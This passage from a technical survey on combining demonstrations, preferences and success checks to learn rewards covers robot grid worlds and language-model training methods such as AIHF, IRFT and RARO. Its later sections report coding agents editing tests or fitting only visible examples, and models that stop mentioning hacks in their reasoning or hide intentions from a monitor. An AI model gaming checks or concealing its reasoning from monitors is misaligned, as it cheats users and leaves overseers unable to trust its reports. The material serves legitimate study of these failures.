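*MAVRL*'s experiments contain a similar case. In two grid worlds, the simulated people were nearly random in one type of feedback while the learner assumed they were nearly perfect. When the unreliable type was preferences, the combined method kept at least 90% of its score, and it did as well with faulty ratings or stops. When the demonstrations were unreliable, it kept only 38% on one grid and 50% on the other. Each grid had a single demonstration, against 64 preferences, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The learner treated every step of that demonstration as a careful choice, so it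 could outweigh hundreds of better signals. (With ten runs per condition, these percentages are rough.)

### Keeping several rewards open

If two sources confidently support different rewards, at least one of them is wrong, and the learner may have no way to tell which. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue that the learner should then fall back on a broader distribution over rewards. Their example is Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may be trying to eat better and failing.

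Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), takes the two inferred rewards and repeats three steps.

1. Draw a random proportion q between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories in which a share q comes from an agent that follows one reward and the rest from an agent that follows the other.
3. Use IRL to find a single reward that explains the whole set.

Each repetition gives one reward, and these rewards form the distribution. In the muddy room with β = 1, an agent with b = −0.5 delivers 62% of the time and one with b = −3 delivers 12% of the time. Every reward that MIRD produces from these two leads to a delivery rate in between.

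Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove this for any reward that is a weighted sum of features, provided the agent plans with the same β used in the IRL step. An agent that follows any reward in the distribution therefore earns at least as much true reward as the worse of the two original agents, though this guarantees little if both of those agents are bad.

The planner avoids actions that would destroy its ability to do well under other rewards in the distribution. A small cooking simulation shows a drawback of this caution. The agent has flour, which it can turn into pasta or dough, and it can turn the dough into cake or toast. It can't undo any of these steps. One reward gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 points for toast, and both give 1 point for pasta.

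Adding the two rewards makes the agent commit to cake or toast. With MIRD, it makes dough, which is useful for both, and then stops. A more cautious version, MIRD-IF, allows for each source being wrong about some of the weights. It includes rewards under which neither cake nor toast is worth anything, so the agent cooks nothing and keeps the flour in case someone wants pasta.

The better version depends on whether both sources could be wrong about cake and toast, and we can't tell that from the two rewards. Even plain MIRD sometimes did nothing when it should have made dough, because the IRL step had given dough a negative weight. Stopping halfway makes sense if the agent can then ask Alice what she wants, but the agent didn't ask any questions in the experiments.

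### When two people want different things

Two sources can also disagree without either being wrong. In an experiment for *LEMUR* (2026), two people each compared clips of a simulated running cheetah, giving 200 answers in under 30 minutes. The agent trained on one person's answers took long, bounding strides, while the agent trained on the other's ran in a low crouch and covered less ground.

*LEMUR* learns a set of policies from both people's feedback, including one that balances their preferences. A learner that multiplied all 400 likelihoods would treat their difference in taste as noise around one shared reward. The experiment shows that the method can work with human answers, but not how well it would work for the public, because both people were authors on the paper and the results are descriptions of the gaits.

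### Agreement between signals with the same error

Agreement between signals can also be misleading when one person provides all of them. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that feedback depends on the state of the person giving it, including how much they know and how tired they are. A demonstration and a success label from the same tired person may contain the same mistake.

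Suppose a customer wants a parcel at one of two doors. There is a 10% chance that the owner has confused the doors, but the owner makes no other mistakes. The owner demonstrates a delivery, labels another attempt and answers a comparison. These three signals always agree and are right 90% of the time, so the true odds in favour of the indicated door are 9 to 1. A learner that treats them as independent signals, each with a 10% chance of error, calculates the odds as 9 × 9 × 9 to 1, or 729 to 1.

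Broadening the distribution doesn't help here, because MIRD does this only where the original rewards disagree. If both lead to the same behaviour on some feature, so does every reward MIRD produces. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that this is a problem when the shared behaviour is undesirable. Estimating β wouldn't reveal the confusion either, because the owner could give perfect feedback on every calibration reward and still have the wrong door in mind for this customer.

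Simulations rarely include errors that are shared across types of feedback. *MAVRL* corrupted all four of its feedback types at once, but added separate noise to each. In the six-type study, all the feedback came from the same pool of trajectories. This made the comparison between types fairer, but it also gave every type the same gaps, which averaging the models could not fill.

More feedback from the owner would leave the odds at 9 to 1. One matching label from a second person, who has an independent 10% chance of confusing the doors, would raise them to 81 to 1.

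## How do these combinations work in language models?

Developers of language models use the same kinds of signal as robot designers, usually one after another. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the model, and a trajectory is a complete answer. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the ambiguity caused by slippery tiles doesn't arise.

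For language models, a demonstration is an example answer to a prompt, and a preference is a judgement that one of two answers is better. Success labels come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final answer matches a known one. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The prompt is an instruction in words, so each demonstration comes with a partial description of its goal.

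### The usual order of training

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard recipe as having three stages.

1. Supervised fine-tuning makes the example answers as probable as possible. This is behavioural cloning.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers from comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
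3. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the fine-tuned model π_SFT. The number τ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

Automatic checks can replace the learned reward in the third stage or come after it. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists example responses, human preferences and reinforcement learning on problem-solving data. It also lists a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems.

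### What a later stage can undo

In the third stage, the example answers affect the policy only through the penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's fine-tuned probability by exp(r/τ), the same rule behind the wrong-drawer failures in robots. Suppose the examples made a careful answer 100 times as probable as a careless one. The two become about equally probable if the careless answer's reward is 4.6τ higher. With τ = 0.1, that is a difference of 0.46, which corresponds to people preferring the careless answer only 61% of the time.

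Li, Zeng and colleagues report an example of such a loss. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters solved 39.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Zephyr, a version with further training on comparisons, solved 33.5%, although its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 43.0% to 55.2%. The loss in mathematics isn't inevitable, because when Li, Zeng and colleagues trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model, its GSM8K score fell only to 39.2%.

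Fine-tuning can also erase what the model learned earlier. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to three answers and is then fine-tuned on one of them. Training to convergence gives that answer a probability of 1 and the other two 0, even if they were also good.

### Learning a reward from the example answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, use this three-answer example to argue for learning a reward in the first stage too. They look for the reward r that maximises

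average of log π_r(y | x) over the example answers

where π_r is the best policy for r, with a penalty for leaving the starting model. To improve the reward, they raise it on example answers and lower it on answers that the current policy writes. This is the maximum-entropy update from earlier, with sampled answers in place of a sum over all trajectories.

If the reward must lie between 0 and 1 and τ is 1, the demonstrated answer gets a probability of 58% and the others keep 21% each. The probability stops at 58% only because the reward is limited. Any policy that gives every answer some probability equals the starting model multiplied by exp(r/τ) for some reward r, so without a limit the reward would keep growing until the policy matched ordinary fine-tuning.

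Two algorithms implement this idea. RFT trains a separate reward model, while IRFT treats the logarithm of π/π_start as the reward and so needs only one model. IRFT raises the probability of each example answer and lowers that of an answer the model wrote itself. If the model's answers come from its current version, lowering their probability has no effect on average, because probabilities must sum to one, so the average update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. In practice, IRFT samples from a slightly older version and makes smaller updates once the example's reward is well above that of the model's answer. Any systematic improvement over ordinary fine-tuning must come from these two differences.

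IRFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03. SPIN, an earlier method that Li, Li and colleagues show to be a special case of IRFT, reached 61.02. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the best IRFT average was 37.69, compared with 37.27 both before training and after ordinary fine-tuning.

A different test by Li, Li and colleagues gives better evidence that the model's own answers are useful as negative examples. They trained only on the preferred answers from a set of comparisons. On new pairs, the ordinary fine-tuned model gave the rejected answer a higher probability, while RFT and IRFT gave the preferred answer a higher probability. Like LEOPARD's ranking of demonstrations, using the model's own answers as negative examples can penalise good answers once the model's answers are as good as the demonstrations.

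### Examples and comparisons in one objective

If demonstrations contain information about the reward, the reward model should learn from them as well as from comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues' method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), maximises

w · (log-likelihood of the examples under π_r) + (log-likelihood of the comparisons under r)

where w sets the weight of the examples. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current reward and updating the reward with both kinds of data.

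An analysis of an idealised case shows how AIHF differs from training in separate stages. A prompt has two possible answers, and 700 of 1,000 example writers chose A while 300 chose B, but two of three comparisons favour B. Training in separate stages multiplies the odds of 7 to 3 from the examples by 1 to 2 from the comparisons, so the final policy chooses A only 54% of the time. AIHF pools the counts, which gives A 701 out of 1,003, so its policy chooses A 70% of the time. The three noisy comparisons therefore barely change the result from the 1,000 examples.

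Pooling can also be a mistake. Suppose 990 writers gave a careless answer and 10 gave a careful one, and all 30 comparisons favour the careful answer. The separate stages would learn to give the careful answer every time. With pooling, the careful answer gets only 40 of the 1,030 counts, or 4%, because the method treats an answer's popularity among writers as evidence of its quality. A smaller w would correct this, but to choose it, someone has to know that the examples are poor.

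In the 7-billion-parameter tests, AIHF averaged 64.75 on the six benchmarks, compared with 63.19 for DPO, and scored 40.6% on GSM8K. More than half of its lead over DPO came from TruthfulQA. A simpler version, which adds the likelihood of the examples to DPO's objective, averaged 64.28 with a weight of 0.0001 on the examples and 63.46 with 0.01. (The log-likelihood of an answer adds up over all its tokens, so even a small weight can matter.)

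The examples also improved the reward model, mainly on reasoning. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer, reasoning accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, while accuracy in the other three categories changed by about one percentage point or less.

Joint training helped more when comparisons were scarce. With a 1-billion-parameter model, 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, answers scored 1.17 after joint training with AIHF and 0.71 after training in separate stages. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90. A separate reward model assigned these scores, so they don't directly measure human preferences.

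### Expert solutions without a checker

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, but experts often leave only the answer, and fine-tuning on those answers doesn't teach the steps. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) instead learn a reward from expert answers and use it to train a model to reason. Their method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles.

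1. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. As the critic, it sees this answer next to the expert's, in unknown order, and says which is the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 point for being right, and the policy earns 1 point when the critic picks its answer. A tie earns each of them a fixed part of a point.

Reinforcement learning then improves both the policy and critic roles. Letting the critic declare a tie matters once the policy is nearly as good as the expert, because a critic forced to choose would be guessing, and the policy's reward would be mostly noise. With a tie reward of 0.55, the critic earns the most reward on average by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure of its choice.

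Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks with the Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains general mathematics problems. In the third task, the model writes poems, which GPT-5 compared with an expert's poems.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poems that beat the expert's, 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
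| None | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Automatic checker | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | not possible |

RARO performed nearly as well as training with the checker on Countdown. On DeepMath, it achieved 55% to 60% of the improvement from training with the checker at each of three model sizes, so expert answers replaced much, but not all, of the information in the success labels.

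The mathematics results still depend partly on checking answers. The critic always receives the expert's answer alongside the model's, so it can detect a mismatch without solving the problem. The best version of each model was also selected by its accuracy on validation problems, which requires a checker. The poetry test is closer to the intended use, although its judge was another language model.

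RARO also depends on a store of past answers, which Cai and colleagues used in training the critic so that it wouldn't forget what it had learned about earlier answers. Without the store, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, no better than fine-tuning.

The trained critic can also choose between answers. When the smallest model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic picked one by a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 53.6%. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) had used a reward learned from demonstrations in this way, but did not train the policy and the classifier together.

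### Expert solutions alongside a checker

When a checker exists, expert solutions can help with problems the model never solves. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) adds solutions from a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1, to the group. Suppose the group contains seven attempts by the model and one correct expert solution. If all seven attempts fail, the average reward is 1/8 and the expert solution is 0.875 above it, so the model learns mainly by imitation. If six of the seven succeed, the average is 7/8 and the expert solution is only 0.125 above it, so the model learns mostly from its own attempts. The weight on the demonstration therefore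 falls as the model improves, without a preset schedule.

Other methods show the model part of the expert's solution and let it finish the problem. According to *MOER* (2026), the model may still fail after a good start, and training on those failures can reduce the method to ordinary reinforcement learning or make it collapse, with increasingly long answers. MOER checks the completed answers, uses a rollback step to keep the guided ones correct, and shows less of the expert's solution as training progresses.

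The model also has to work later without the hints. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) therefore treats guided attempts as data from a different policy and uses them to train the model to act when given only the task.

A demonstration can make cheating easier, because a model that sees a complete expert solution during training can copy the answer and pass the check without solving the problem. *Hide to Guide* (2026) describes this as an unintended channel for reward hacking. Its method blanks out key parts of the solution for the model to fill in and keeps the checker and the reward the same.

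### Passing the tests without doing the task

Tests are a partial specification of what a program should do, and a model can satisfy them without satisfying the user. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways coding agents might do this. An agent can change the tests or their expected outputs, write code that works only on the visible examples, or base its final changes on guesses about how the grader works. Like the robot that held its parcel up to the camera, such an agent passes the check without doing what the user wanted, but it may also be able to change the check itself.

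*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem by giving agents a written specification and visible tests, then running hidden tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden ones combine them as a real user would. For example, a program might sort a list correctly and filter it correctly, but fail when a user does both. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones.

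A written specification therefore doesn't prevent the gap, even though it contains the information needed to pass the hidden tests. SpecBench doesn't show how much the specification helps, because it has no comparison with agents that lacked one, and it doesn't test whether demonstrations would help. The gap may also partly reflect limited skill rather than gaming, since combining features is harder than implementing each one separately. Smaller models had larger gaps, which fits either explanation.

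Models differ greatly in how often they hack rewards. The security company Gray Swan recorded reward hacking in 62.8% of trials with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, an article on Developpez.com. So training a language model doesn't inevitably lead to frequent reward hacking, but we can't tell from these rates which part of the training caused the difference.

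The penalty for moving away from an earlier model helps preserve what the demonstrations taught, but it does not always prevent cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with this penalty still learned to cheat on the tests, while their written reasoning described an attempt to solve the problem properly. This may be because the penalty adds up over all the tokens, so a long stretch of honest-looking reasoning followed by a few lines of cheating incurs a smaller penalty than reasoning that discusses the cheat throughout.

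### Penalising what the model writes about its shortcuts

Google observed a similar gap between what a model wrote and what it did when a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

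Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. This assumes that the percentages all refer to the same kind of hack. Anyone who judged the run by the model's wording would have seen a large improvement, although the behaviour was getting worse.

Such a penalty fails because it doesn't lower the reward for a shortcut that the reasoning never mentions. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes half the time, a shortcut always passes, and training subtracts 0.8 points if the reasoning mentions the shortcut. An honest attempt then earns 0.5 points on average, a mentioned shortcut earns 0.2, and an unmentioned one earns 1. The penalty makes an honest attempt score higher than a mentioned shortcut, but even a larger penalty can't make it score higher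 than an unmentioned one.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model discovered more shortcuts.

How strongly agents are trained against a monitor also matters. In experiments at OpenAI, *CoT Monitoring* found that mild training against a monitor that read the agents' reasoning made them more capable and better behaved. With too much training, they hid their intentions and kept hacking at a significant rate.

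### What doesn't carry over from small control problems

The delivery robot's reward had two weights, so a few inequalities were enough to draw its feasible set. Nobody can do this for a language model. The reward model may have billions of weights, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers to a single prompt. Li, Li and colleagues point out that with so many possible answers, even the KL penalty can't be computed exactly, so training relies on samples.

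Developers therefore can't calculate how much regret the remaining rewards allow, or use that figure to decide when they have enough feedback. They work with one reward model at a time and test the resulting policy. These tests can reveal an off-task reward only in the situations they cover.

The demonstrations also come from many people. Cai and colleagues suggest highly rated answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, as a source of expert data. The people who write these answers may want to teach a beginner, settle a technical dispute or give the shortest answer that works. On a grid of 25 cells, MOCI could look for two types of demonstrator with different goals, but nobody knows how many types contributed to a large text collection, and writers rarely state their aims.

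Treating all these authors as one person can produce a model that almost always follows the majority. Suppose 60% of authors write brief answers to a question and 40% write detailed ones, each group for good reasons. A maximum-entropy learner with β = 1 infers that a brief answer is worth 0.41 points more, just as it would for one person with a mild preference. If reinforcement learning maximises this reward with τ = 0.1, starting from a model that reproduces the 60–40 split, the resulting model will give the brief answer 99% of the time.
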